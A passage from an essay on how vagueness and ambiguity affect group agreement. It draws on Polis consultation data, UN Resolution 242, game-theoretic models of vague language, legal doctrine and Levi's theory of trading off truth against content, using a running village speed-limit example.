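The range of ambiguity was probably limited too. A Polis screen that Goldberg and colleagues reproduce advises participants to be clear and concise and limits each submission to 140 characters. Moderators then removed about half of the submissions in the data. The Habermas statements had each already ranked first in a group. Neither source includes text like a treaty clause that experienced negotiators have spent days making acceptable to both sides.

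Finally, the statements are about what somebody ought to do, and an additional possible meaning can only make a cautious reader less likely to agree. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest that ambiguous statements may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice. The responses of cautious and hopeful readers could also cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero. People might respond differently to ambiguous statements of fact, which don't give anybody permission to act.

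### Which claim about vagueness this counts against

Even with these doubts, the result is evidence against the claim that opposed groups will reliably support a sentence because each can read its own view into it. Ambiguous statements had no general advantage in these consultations. Ambiguity may still have helped in some cases, since a correlation near zero could come from some ambiguous statements pleasing both sides and others alarming both. Where a statement won over both groups, the votes don't show how much their readings of it had in common.

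The result does not bear on the claim that anyone who supports a statement will, if consistent, also support a weaker version of it. Everyone in the village agrees on what each of the statements "The limit should be 20" and "The limit should be 20 or 30" means, so both have a DELTA score of 0, although the weaker statement has more supporters. Testing the claim on Polis would require comparing statements by what they rule out, preferably in pairs where one statement rules out everything the other does and more.

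For the same reason, the worry about generic posts is still unresolved. "We should protect the climate without wasting money" may be clear to nearly everyone but too weak to guide a government. If so, it would get a low ambiguity score however much support it attracted.

### Writing to maximize support

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 American university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. A language model used interviews with 90 people to predict how much each of them would support every draft. Unlike the people who wrote statements on Polis, the students could revise their drafts against these predictions as often as they liked. Those whose policies won the most predicted support received an extra $50.

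Some students could listen to clips in which the interviewees explained their views. The others saw only how predicted support was distributed. Both groups started near 50% and ended at about 70–75%, but the students who heard no reasons tended to write lower-quality statements:

| Average rating | Maximum | Students who heard reasons | Students who saw only support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | 3 | 1.68 | 1.57 |
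| Gives reasons | 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Acknowledges other perspectives | 1 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Overall quality | 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Overall quality gives equal weight to the other three ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. The difference in overall quality narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053). About four-fifths of it comes from the rating for acknowledging other perspectives, the only one of the three that showed a clear difference.

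In interviews, some students said they had been vague on purpose. One who had seen only the support figures tried to sound neutral by adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself". Another, who had heard the clips, chose to say less, concluding that "the less you say, it seems better".

But the ratings don't show that the students without clips kept up by being vague, since their statements were almost as specific as the others. In both groups, the average fell between naming a direction, such as raising the minimum wage, and naming a figure or condition. Their main omission was any recognition of competing concerns, which did not lower predicted support. A specific statement can also lack one clear meaning, as when it includes an exact figure but is convoluted.

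We also don't know whether real people would have supported these statements as much as the model predicted. Ravi and colleagues found the model's predictions 82% accurate, but they checked them only against the interviewees' views on the two original proposals, one of which was a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Wording that obscures a policy might raise the predicted support but make an actual voter suspicious. The interviewees could settle this by voting on the students' final drafts and then saying which specific policies each draft would allow.

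## Deliberate vagueness in agreements, and what happens afterwards

The students who wrote for predicted support were trying to please strangers, but negotiators usually know what the other side wants. They sometimes choose a sentence because each side can read it differently. Diplomats call this *constructive ambiguity*, a term they usually credit to Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State in the mid-1970s. It lets both governments tell their own people that they conceded nothing, then move on to matters they can settle.

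### Resolution 242

In June 1967 Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria and captured Sinai, Gaza, the West Bank, the Old City of Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. That November, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for the British-drafted *Resolution 242* (1967). It names two principles for a lasting peace. One is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The other is an end to the state of war, with every state in the area living within "secure and recognized boundaries".

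The English phrase has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". The French text, which is also official, has "des territoires occupés", and the natural translation of "des" here is "from the". In the German version of the UN Security Council's *S/RES/242 (1967)*, the translator added a footnote giving both wordings.

The delegates explained their positions at the meeting where they voted. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Mideast situation* (1967), includes these:

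| Delegation | Position on withdrawal |
| --- | --- |
| India | Israel must leave all the territories, though the parties may agree to adjust borders |
| Soviet Union | The same as India |
| France | The French text leaves no room for doubt |
| Argentina | Voted in favour, but would have preferred "all the territories" |
| United States | The parties themselves must work out the boundaries |
| Israel (no vote) | The cease-fire lines stand until peace treaties set agreed boundaries |

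Before the vote, India's delegate explained how he interpreted the text and listed the places he had in mind. Afterwards Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, told him not to read into the text "adjectives and place-names" that weren't there. Eban said the negotiators had discussed those words at length and deliberately left them out. He added that he would send his government only the English version.

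Everybody at the table knew that the readings differed, so this was not pseudo-agreement. Lord Caradon, the British delegate who had steered the text through, said so just before the vote: "All of us, no doubt, have our own views and interpretations and understandings." Dean Rusk, then the American Secretary of State, later said that the United States had wanted to leave the point vague for future negotiation.

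Later recollections are less reliable than the record. COJS's *November 22, 1967 The Six-Day War* quotes George Brown, the British Foreign Secretary in 1967, as saying in 1970 that the phrase meant Israel would not withdraw from all the territories. It also quotes Eugene Rostow, an American who helped draft the text, as saying that the General Assembly and the Security Council had defeated every motion to add "the" or "all the". But at the November meeting, India and its co-sponsors chose not to put their draft, which required full withdrawal, to a vote.

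### What the readings had in common

We can compare India's reading with Israel's by asking which outcomes each would allow.

| Outcome | India's reading | Israel's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel's neighbours stay at war with it indefinitely | excluded | excluded |
| Israel leaves all the territories and its neighbours make peace | allowed | allowed |
| Israel keeps some land with its neighbours' agreement | allowed | allowed |
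| Israel holds the land for as long as nobody agrees on a boundary | excluded | allowed |

Both readings ruled out permanent war and allowed the parties to move a border by agreement. They differed on what would happen before an agreement, and the resolution gave no order or timetable for its two principles. Brown's 1970 reading was further from India's because it ruled out a full withdrawal.

The Council could have stated the common ground plainly, such as "Israel will withdraw from some or all of the territories, as the parties agree." India's delegate would presumably have voted against this, because he had said that he could not accept any decision that left conquered territory out of the withdrawal. Nigeria had co-sponsored the Indian draft, but its delegate explained that the parties were not all ready to cooperate with a UN representative on terms of full withdrawal, so a plain demand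 for it would have failed.

For a statement of belief, a plain list of alternatives works at least as well as an ambiguous sentence, but if the text is a commitment, cautious parties won't sign such a list. They may still sign an ambiguous text if they can record their own interpretation of it, as India did.

Syria, which had no vote, rejected the text. Its delegate quoted a news agency report that Israel "could live" with the British wording, which set no timetable and didn't mention the old armistice lines. He saw the wording that made the text acceptable to Israel as a reason to expect the worst from it.

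### Why people who agree are vague

Governments that disagree have an obvious motive for loose wording. Lipman asks why people are also vague when they want the same thing.

In his model, a speaker observes a fact and chooses one of a limited number of words. A listener hears the word and acts, and both receive the same payoff. A word is precise if the speaker uses it for a definite set of facts. It is vague if she chooses between words partly at random, so the listener learns only that some facts have become more likely.

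Lipman proves that a vague language can't do better than the best precise one. Suppose the speaker uses precise language *s* with probability *p* and precise language *t* otherwise. For any given way in which the listener responds, their expected payoff is

V = p × V(s) + (1 − p) × V(t).

The average of two numbers is never higher than the larger one, so they would do at least as well if she always used the better language.

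In his example, a speaker must describe Mr. X to someone picking him up at an airport. She knows his height but can say only "short" or "tall". The listener can see who is tallest and who is shortest, but not anyone's exact height. The speaker does best to say "tall" if Mr. X is above the median height, and the listener should then try the tallest person. If there are two other people at the airport and heights are evenly spread, this works 58% of the time. If the speaker tossed a coin to choose between a cutoff at the 40th percentile and one at the 60th, it would work 57% of the time.

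Some obvious replies fail within the model. If "tall" has to mean something different for babies and basketball players, people could use a precise cutoff for each. If the speaker can't judge heights exactly, she could be precise about how likely each height is.

Lipman thinks that vagueness plainly helps people and that the models leave out the reason, but he doesn't claim to know what it is. His whole abstract is "I don't know." He suggests, among other things, that people can't foresee every situation their words will have to cover. A contract may require a party to act "with all due speed" because its drafters can't list every emergency that might arise but expect to recognize a reasonable response when they see one. If so, even parties with no disagreement to hide would have a reason to leave a term vague.

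### Why people who disagree are vaguer

In *Intentional Vagueness*, Blume and Board (2008) drop the assumption of shared interests. They also assume that language is imperfect, so a listener's interpretation is the speaker's message plus a random error.

Suppose a road is either quiet or dangerous, and only one resident knows which. The council will spend some fraction of its safety budget there. It wants to spend 0 on a quiet road and 1 on a dangerous one, but the resident always wants b more than that. If t is 0 for a quiet road and 1 for a dangerous one, and a is what the council spends, then

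resident's payoff = −(t + b − a)²

council's payoff = −(t − a)².

Suppose b is 0.6 and the road is quiet, so she wants spending of 0.6. If language were perfect and the council believed her, telling the truth would bring spending of 0, which is 0.6 too low for her. Calling the road dangerous would bring spending of 1, which is only 0.4 too high. So she would lie, and the council, knowing this, would ignore her.

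If the council starts out 75% sure that the road is dangerous and learns nothing more, it will spend 0.75, which is too much even for her. The random error lets her bring that figure down a little. She sends a message close to the one for a dangerous road, and the council, unsure what she meant, spends something in between. In this model, a perfect language can carry information only if b is at most ½. A language with random errors can carry information whenever b is less than the council's initial probability of danger, and in this sense vagueness can reduce the effects of a conflict.

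The resident is also vaguer than she has to be. On a message scale from 0 to 1, she always sends 1 for a dangerous road. The clearest message for a quiet road would be 0. But if b is ½, the council's initial probability θ is ¾ and the error has a standard deviation σ of ½, she sends

1 − σ√(2 ln(θ/(1 − θ))) = 0.26.

Blume and Board call this *intentional vagueness* and prove that it grows with b near any equilibrium that the players would return to after a small disturbance. The result is weaker when there are more than two kinds of road, because a change in one message alters how the council interprets the others. Errors can also do harm. If θ is 0.1, b is 0.3 and σ is 1, the council learns nothing, although with a perfect language the resident could have told the truth.

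The model has one informed speaker and one listener, so it fits a government hinting at concessions it might make better than it fits two sides drafting a joint text. The delegates in 1967 had already told each other what they wanted. Still, Resolution 242 follows the pattern we would expect, since it is clear about appointing a UN representative, which few opposed, and vague about withdrawal.

### Vagueness inside organisations

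In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), Eric Eisenberg argued against the usual advice that managers should always be clear. He thought ambiguity promotes "unified diversity", meaning people can belong to one organisation while keeping different views of what it is for. A hospital's doctors and accountants can both work under the motto "Patients first", even if they would spend the hospital's money differently. Eisenberg also thought ambiguity makes change easier, presumably because an organisation can keep its motto while changing its practices.

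His third, less attractive effect is that ambiguity strengthens whatever people already think of the speaker, which helps preserve privileged positions. Staff who trust a manager will read a vague statement charitably, much as voters did with vague candidates from their own party. Power also matters. Institute for PR's *Topic: Ambiguous Communication* describes Annette Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company whose managers gave ambiguous directions. Such directions are supposed to encourage many viewpoints, but Markham was concerned that employees may not feel free to voice theirs to a boss.

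Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, found both good and bad effects of vagueness in the research that followed. Both appeared at Owen's House, a democratically run collective, where vague job descriptions made key posts unworkable and helped to cause a crisis. But vague bylaws also allowed members to reinterpret the collective's goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent.

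### Who decides what the text requires

Signing an ambiguous text passes the disagreement to whoever has to apply it. In 1967 that task fell partly to the UN's special representative, the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring. Ethiopia's delegate had wanted guidelines that left Jarring "reasonable room and discretion". In 1971 Jarring asked Egypt to commit to peace and Israel to commit to leaving Sinai. Egypt agreed, with conditions, but Israel replied that it would not return to the prewar lines, and Jarring could not impose either reading.

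When nobody can impose a reading, the side that already holds what is in dispute can act on its own, so delay hurts the other side more. Israel's army stayed in the occupied territories, and Syria's delegate had already complained at the 1967 meeting about new Israeli settlements there.

The resolution did give later negotiators a text that both sides accepted. Egypt and Israel used it as the basis for their talks at Camp David in 1978, and the following year they signed a treaty that specified the border and returned all of Sinai to Egypt. The West Bank and the Golan Heights remained in dispute. Clearer wording might have prevented some of the arguments, but a clearer resolution would probably not have passed in 1967.

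Constructive ambiguity worked faster after the war of 1973. Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal, and the Security Council had told both sides to return to their positions of October 22. In November, Egypt and Israel agreed to discuss "the question of the return to the October 22 positions" as part of a wider separation of forces. Egypt took this as a demand that Israel go back, while Israel took it as a subject for talks. Two months later they agreed on entirely new lines, which made the old positions irrelevant. Time could resolve that dispute because it was about temporary positions, unlike a dispute about who should own the land.

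### Void for vagueness

States that sign an ambiguous treaty choose to take the risk, but a person accused of a crime never negotiated the law. American courts therefore refuse, under the *void for vagueness* doctrine, to enforce a criminal law that ordinary people can't understand or that gives the police and the courts no real standard to apply.

In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. Different things annoy different people, so nobody could know beforehand what was illegal, and a police officer could use the ordinance against anyone he disliked. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court called the lack of guidelines for the police the more important of the two faults.

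Judges may also be unable to give a vague law a settled meaning. One federal statute lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that carried "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Between 2007 and 2011, the Supreme Court decided that attempted burglary and fleeing the police by car met this description, but that drunk driving and failing to report to prison did not. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it gave up looking for a consistent test and held the clause void.

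Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts still accept words such as "reasonable" in many laws, and they are less strict about business regulations than about criminal laws. The doctrine doesn't apply to treaties or private contracts, where the parties can ask for clearer terms before they sign.

### Defending one claim and using another

Loose wording also makes it possible to misuse an endorsement. A speaker can make a strong, interesting claim, defend a weak, obvious one instead when challenged, and return to the strong one when the critic has left. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described this method in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), a criticism of postmodernist writing about truth and knowledge. He named it after the *motte-and-bailey* castle, where people wanted to live in the bailey, a pleasant but poorly defended area, and retreated to the motte, a mound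 with a tower, when attacked.

Suppose a campaigner collects all ten residents' signatures for "The speed limit should keep children safe" and tells the council that the whole village wants 20 mph. When a resident who wants 40 mph objects, she answers that the petition only asks for children to be safe, and surely he isn't against that. At the next meeting she again presents the ten signatures as support for 20 mph, although only three of the ten residents think that limit is right.

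She mistakenly reverses the argument about weaker claims, counting support for a weak claim as support for a stronger one. The council can learn almost nothing from the ten signatures about how many people want 20.

Retreating to a weaker claim can be honest. Someone who gives up a strong claim under criticism and doesn't return to it has changed her mind. And if some members of a movement make the strong claim while others defend the weak one, perhaps no single person is doing both. A critic can check by asking the speaker which claim she means and then watching which one she uses afterwards.

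Something close to this happened after the vote on Resolution 242. The Soviet delegate told the Council that every member had understood the text to require withdrawal from all the territories. He was treating a unanimous vote on loose wording as support for one strong reading of it. This was only half of Shackel's manoeuvre, because he never retreated to a weaker reading. Arthur Goldberg, the American delegate, asked to speak again and said that he had voted for the draft resolution, not for anyone's speech except his own.

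## When agreement must cost content, and when it need not

A clear demand for full Israeli withdrawal would probably have failed in 1967, but in 1979 Egypt and Israel signed a treaty that specified their border. So negotiators can sometimes add detail and still get everyone to sign. The *content–acceptance trade-off* is the claim that a statement can gain acceptance only by giving up content. The claim holds under four conditions, and a drafter who wants to avoid the trade-off has to find one that isn't met.

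### When the trade-off is unavoidable

The proof about weaker claims assumed that beliefs stay fixed, that everyone reads each statement the same way, and that people endorse exactly the statements they believe. It also compared only pairs of statements in which one implies the other. Under these four conditions, if one statement has more supporters than the other, it must be the weaker one, so a drafter who wants the extra supporters has to give up content.

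Adding content to a statement loses supporters only if somebody's live set (the possibilities they consider open) fits the weaker statement but not the stronger one. Excluding a limit that nobody considers possible therefore loses no supporters.

A drafter can sometimes exclude a limit without losing support, even if somebody still considers that limit possible. If the resident who is certain of 40 moves away, "20 or 40" and "20" each have three supporters. One resident is still undecided between 30 and 40, but dropping 40 doesn't lose her support because she never accepted "20 or 40".

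Dropping the condition that everyone reads the statement the same way doesn't help much, because different readings can't add shared content, and Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous wording didn't generally increase support. Relaxing the other three conditions is a more promising way to gain agreement without losing content.

### Changing what people believe

Suppose the road engineer measures stopping distances and finds that a car at 30 mph can't stop between the bend and the school crossing. The two residents who were undecided between 20 and 30 now rule out 30, and support for "20" rises from three to five.

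The two residents who were certain of 30 are harder to persuade, because the measurement contradicts the only limit they considered possible. They have to admit that 20 might be right before they can conclude that it is. The philosopher Isaac Levi described a step of this kind. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, quotes his example of two inquirers who disagree and retreat to the beliefs they share, so that neither assumes the other is wrong. Levi says both give up information, but try to give up no more than they need to. He doesn't claim that this is always worthwhile, but he thought inquirers could look ahead and give up some beliefs now to make room for more informative ones later.

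The numbers change if the two residents retreat to "20 or 30" and then accept the measurement. The two residents who favour higher limits don't trust the engineer, so they keep their views.

| The limit should be ... | Accept it before | Accept it after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3 | 7 |
| 20 or 30 | 7 | 7 |
| 20, 30 or 40 | 9 | 9 |

"20" now has as many supporters as "20 or 30" had before, and it rules out one more limit. The proof still holds at each moment, but the village can make a more precise statement without losing anyone who accepted the looser one.

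This works only if people trust the same evidence and are willing to reconsider. Evidence can also make people less certain. If the engineer had instead found that cars sometimes can't stop even at 20 on wet roads, the three residents who were certain of 20 might have started to consider 10 as well. "20" would then have had no supporters, and the most specific statement they could have agreed on was "10 or 20".

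Discussion without new evidence can also bring people closer together. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups that used the Habermas Machine moved towards a common position. But people can move closer by becoming less sure of themselves or by giving in to social pressure. To find out whether their live sets have shrunk, we would have to ask what each person now rules out and why.

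### Searching for a better statement

The trade-off doesn't apply to statements that aren't nested. For example, a drafter who replaces "10 or 40" with "20" gains both content and support. Of the village's fifteen statements, only four have the most support among statements that exclude the same number of limits: "20", "20 or 30", "20, 30 or 40" and the tautology.

A drafter who starts with any of the other eleven can gain support without excluding fewer limits. Once she reaches one of these four, any further gain in support requires excluding fewer limits. This trade-off exists in every group. If we take the most popular statement that excludes two limits and let one of them back in, the resulting weaker statement has at least as many supporters. The most popular statement that excludes one limit must therefore have at least as many supporters as the most popular one that excludes two.

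The number of limits a statement excludes depends on how the council divides the options, so a drafter has to decide which exclusions matter before she can say that one of these statements has more content than another.

With more roads, she also can't list everything. Ten roads with four possible limits each allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete plans, and far more statements about them. Chooi and colleagues propose drawing statements at random from some source, such as a language model, and asking people which they like least. In one version, voters take turns, each striking out an equal share of the statements, starting with those they like least.

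One way to protect minorities is to let a group block a statement if all its members prefer the same large share of alternatives to it. If the group is a fraction t of the voters, that share must be more than 1 − t + ε of all possible statements, where ε is a small tolerance. Suppose there are 100 equally likely drafts and ε is 0.05. Three of the ten residents can block a draft if all three prefer the same 76 others, since 76% is more than 1 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 75%. At least a fraction ε of all statements always escape every such block, so acceptable drafts exist. Finding one reliably takes a number of questions roughly proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many.

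The choice of voting rule matters because a majority can support a harmful statement. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If voters see no difference between the neutral summaries, the Habermas Machine's voting rule will select the insulting one whenever a slight majority prefers it. Under Chooi and colleagues' own rule, even a small minority could block it.

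Their rule doesn't reward content, however, so a bland draft that nobody dislikes could survive every veto. They also tested the method on preferences that ChatGPT had simulated, so the results don't show how real groups would respond. No search can find a good statement that the source never produces. If every draft sets one limit for the whole village, for example, the residents never get to consider a different limit for each road.

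### Trading across issues

Another village has three streets with three residents each. Each resident gains 5 points from a speed limit of 20 on her own street, but loses 2 points for each other street where she has to drive slowly.

| Streets that get a limit of 20 | Each resident of A | Each resident of B | Each resident of C | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +5 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
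| A and B | +3 | +3 | −4 | 6 |
| A, B and C | +1 | +1 | +1 | 9 |

By symmetry, a proposal for any single street gets three votes, but a proposal for all three gets nine. Political scientists call this exchange of support *logrolling*. The full package has more content than any of its parts, and people support it because of the extra content. If the residents of B agreed to "A should have a limit of 20" and left their own street for later, they would have no guarantee that the others would support a limit on B in return.

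The treaty between Egypt and Israel was a trade of this sort, since each government made a concession in return for the other's.

The proof doesn't cover votes like these, because the residents are choosing what to do rather than saying what they believe. A resident of B can vote for a limit of 20 on street A in return for one on her own street, but getting that limit can't convince her that 20 is right for street A. So trades can help people agree on a treaty or a budget, but not on a scientific report.

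Strictly speaking, the single-street proposals aren't weaker than the package either. Anyone voting on "20 on street A" will normally assume that the other streets stay as they are, so the proposal is a different complete plan. If it left the other streets open, cautious residents would want to know what would happen there before they voted.

Trades work best when people care most about different things. If the cost of each slow street rises from 2 points to 3, the full package leaves everybody 1 point worse off and gets no votes. But a package for A and B alone still passes by six votes to three. Each resident of A and B gains 2 points and each resident of C loses 6, so the village as a whole loses 6 points. A detailed agreement with majority support can do more harm than good, and the people it harms may be those who were not part of the bargain.

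Trading partners also have to trust each other unless a single vote settles everything. If the council votes on A in March and B in June, the residents of A may get their limit and then vote against B's.

### Adding conditions

People sometimes object to a rule because of a few cases it covers. Suppose four of ten residents insist on a speed limit of 20 during school hours and don't care about the rest of the day. Another four insist on 30 outside school hours and don't care about the limit during them. The last two would tolerate only 40 at any time.

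| Proposal | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- |
| 20 all day | 4 |
| 30 all day | 4 |
| 20 or 30 all day, whichever the engineer chooses | 0, if everyone is cautious |
| 20 in school hours, 30 otherwise | 8 |

The conditional proposal gets twice as many votes as either simple limit. It also sets the limit for every hour of the day, whereas the third proposal leaves that choice to the engineer and gets no votes from cautious residents.

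Conditions can also reduce a statement's content. "The limit should be 20 in school hours" says less than "The limit should be 20 all day" because it doesn't cover evenings and weekends. In Popper's terms, it is less universal. Adding "and 30 otherwise" covers the remaining hours, but only people who want or will tolerate 30 at those times will vote for it.

A conditional agreement can even make use of a disagreement about facts. Suppose a parent thinks there is an 80% chance that the average speed past the school will be above 28 mph next year, while a delivery driver puts the chance at 10%. The parent wants a limit of 20 mph, and the driver wants to keep it at 30. They could agree to keep 30 for a year and change to 20 if the average is above 28. Both would prefer this to tossing a coin, because the parent thinks it gives her an 80% chance of getting the limit she wants and the driver thinks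 it gives him a 90% chance of keeping his.

This resembles constructive ambiguity in that both sides sign because each expects to win. But unlike the two governments that read Resolution 242 differently, these two sides read the sentence the same way and have agreed on how to settle their dispute.

An agreement like this can fail if the condition is vague or easy to manipulate. If the limit is "20 when children are present", people can argue over whether a teenager at the bus stop counts. Drivers who know where the camera is can slow down for it. Each added exception makes the rule harder to follow, and a driver can't read a road sign that lists five. No condition will help two residents who agree on all the facts but want different limits at half past eight on a school morning.

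### Levi's way of scoring truth and content

When a drafter has run out of such improvements, she has to decide how much content is worth giving up. Levi faced a similar problem in his theory of how a person should decide what to believe. He thought that an inquirer wants her new beliefs to be true and also wants them to be informative. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives Levi's formula for the value of accepting a claim A, which he called its expected epistemic utility:

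E(A) = α × Q(A) + (1 − α) × Cont(A).

Here Q(A) is the probability that the inquirer gives to A, and Cont(A) is A's informational value. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on truth. Levi sets Cont(A) equal to 1 − M(A). If she treats all the options alike, M(A) is the fraction of them that A allows.

Dividing by α and then subtracting the constant (1 − α)/α doesn't change which claim comes first. It gives a simpler score:

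E′(A) = Q(A) − q × M(A), where q = (1 − α)/α.

Levi interpreted q as the inquirer's *boldness*. If q is 0, she never goes beyond what she already knows. He also required q to be at most 1. A contradiction scores 0 and a claim that allows every option scores 1 − q, so if q were above 1, she would prefer accepting a contradiction to learning nothing.

In Olsson's example, someone wants to predict the colour of a liquid after a chemical reaction. She gives red a probability of 0.9, white 0.09 and blue 0.01, and M is 1/3 for each colour.

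| The colour will be ... | Probability | Score if q = 0.3 | Score if q = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| red or white | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| red, white or blue | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The bolder inquirer concludes that the liquid will be red and skips the experiment. The more cautious one concludes only that it will be red or white, and may still run the experiment.

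Both parts of the score are sums over the options, so an option is worth including whenever its probability is greater than q times its M. White is worth including if 0.09 is greater than q/3, that is, if q is below 0.27.

The earlier resident gives the three remaining limits, 20, 30 and 40, probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and M is 1/3 for each. If q is below 0.3, she should keep all three. If q is between 0.3 and 1, she should reject 40 and accept "20 or 30". She would reject 30 as well only if q were above 1.2, which Levi doesn't allow. A neighbour with the same evidence might therefore endorse a different statement just because she is bolder.

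Olsson objects to one part of the theory, Levi's view that "red or white" is a potential answer to the question of what colour the liquid will be. Olsson thinks an answer should end the inquiry, and this one doesn't. It answers the more modest question of what is the strongest conclusion we can draw so far. Similarly, "20 or 30" may be the best summary of what the village knows, but it doesn't settle which sign the council should put up.

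Levi's early theory, like that of the philosopher Carl Hempel, let an inquirer either accept one definite option or suspend judgment completely. He later included partial answers, arguing that anyone who wants to exclude them has to show that they serve the inquiry less well. His argument seems right, although a partial answer can be the best thing to believe without being enough to act on.

### Guessing and believing

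People are often bolder when they guess. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student, Latif, choosing between four law schools. Based on what earlier applicants did, he has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. Dorst and Mandelkern think "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both reasonable guesses, and which one a person prefers depends on how much she values being informative.

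"Yale, Stanford or NYU" would be a strange guess, even though it is more probable (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%). Dorst and Mandelkern explain this with a rule that a guess should never leave out an option while including a less probable one. Breaking this rule is the same mistake as choosing "10 or 40" in the village when a better statement of the same length is available. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) describes the specificity of a guess as the number of answers it rules out, which is how we have been comparing statements about the speed limit.

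Levi's formula never recommends "Yale" alone. M is 1/4 for each school, so with q at most 1, the formula cannot rule out any school with a probability above 25%, and Harvard has 30%. This need not conflict with guessing "Yale", because Levi was describing what a person should add to her settled beliefs, and a guess commits her to much less. But the difference matters for petitions and surveys, since some people may endorse a specific statement as their best guess and others only if they believe it.

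The best guess also depends on how the question is worded. A person can reasonably say "Yale" when asked where Latif will go, but she should say no when asked whether he will go to Yale, because there is a 62% chance that he won't. So a survey may find more support for 20 if residents are asked to name a limit than if they are asked whether they think the limit should be 20.

Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that the same habit helps explain the Linda problem. Participants may have chosen the longer statement because it was the better guess. If so, many of them were answering a different question rather than ignoring the laws of probability.

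### Narrow estimates that miss

Some evidence shows how much people value content. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants knew that the correct answer was 159 and compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". Only the wide estimate included the correct answer, but 90% of participants thought the narrow one was better.

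Yaniv and Foster explained such choices with a model in which people add up an estimate's accuracy and informativeness. They measured error as the distance from the truth to the middle of the range, divided by the width of the range, so the same distance counts as a larger error when the range is narrower.

| Estimate | Middle | Distance from 159 | Width | Distance ÷ width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
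| 140–150 | 145 | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 50–300 | 175 | 16 | 250 | 0.06 |

People preferred the narrow estimate even though it was far less accurate by this measure, which suggests that they chose it for being informative. But the midpoint of the narrow range was also slightly closer to the truth, so people who compared only the midpoints would have made the same choice. A better test would have compared "140–150" with "60–260", whose midpoint of 160 is closer to the truth.

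The result doesn't contradict the trade-off. The participants knew the answer was 159, so they can't have believed it was between 140 and 150. They were judging which estimate was more useful or impressive, and a speaker who wants to be admired may do well to be precise even at the risk of being wrong.

People who produce estimates also tend to make them too narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the right answers to 42 factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Another group, who were not asked to be 95% sure, answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and their ranges were about as wide as the first group's.

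Yaniv and Foster suggest that people give narrow ranges partly because listeners can appreciate precision at once but may have to wait to find out whether an estimate was accurate. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers too specific for their own level of confidence, although they could have been as vague as they liked. Many preferred to say "don't know" when they could. A survey without that option may therefore collect precise answers that people don't really believe.

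Not everyone values precision this much. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, asked how much people would pay for price forecasts with different features. People cared most about whether the range contained the actual price, and less about how narrow it was. People who have to act on a forecast have more reason to want it to be right than people judging a quiz answer.

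### How much weight to give content

A drafter can adapt Levi's formula to a group by using the acceptance share instead of a probability:

score(A) = share(A) − q × M(A).

Levi didn't propose this, and the village's acceptance share isn't a probability, so his shortcut of considering one option at a time no longer works and the drafter has to compare whole statements. With M at 1/4 for each limit, the four best ones have these scores:

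| The limit should be ... | Share | q = 0.2 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 20 or 30 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| 20, 30 or 40 | 0.9 | 0.75 | **0.45** | 0.15 |
| 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 1.0 | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The tautology is the best choice if q is below 0.4, "20, 30 or 40" is best between 0.4 and 0.8, and "20 or 30" is best from 0.8 to 1. In terms of the original weights, the drafter should choose "20 or 30" only if content gets at least 44% of the total. "20" is not the best choice at any weight Levi allows, because it loses too many supporters.

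A village can set q low if it only wants to show that its residents are still on speaking terms, but a council that has to put up a sign should set it high, because a tautology is useless to it. The residents may disagree about q too, but they can then argue about how much they need to decide instead of judging a statement only by how many people sign it.

A flexibly worded sentence that everyone accepts may be worth no more to the group than a tautology. "The limit should keep children safe" has a share of 1 but no shared content, so M is 1 and its score is 1 − q, the same as the tautology's. If the drafter measured M on each resident's own reading instead, the sentence would easily beat every other statement.

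### Several statements instead of one

If no single statement has enough content and enough support, the group can publish several. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) develops a method for writing a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. Each statement represents part of the group, so it doesn't have to satisfy everybody.

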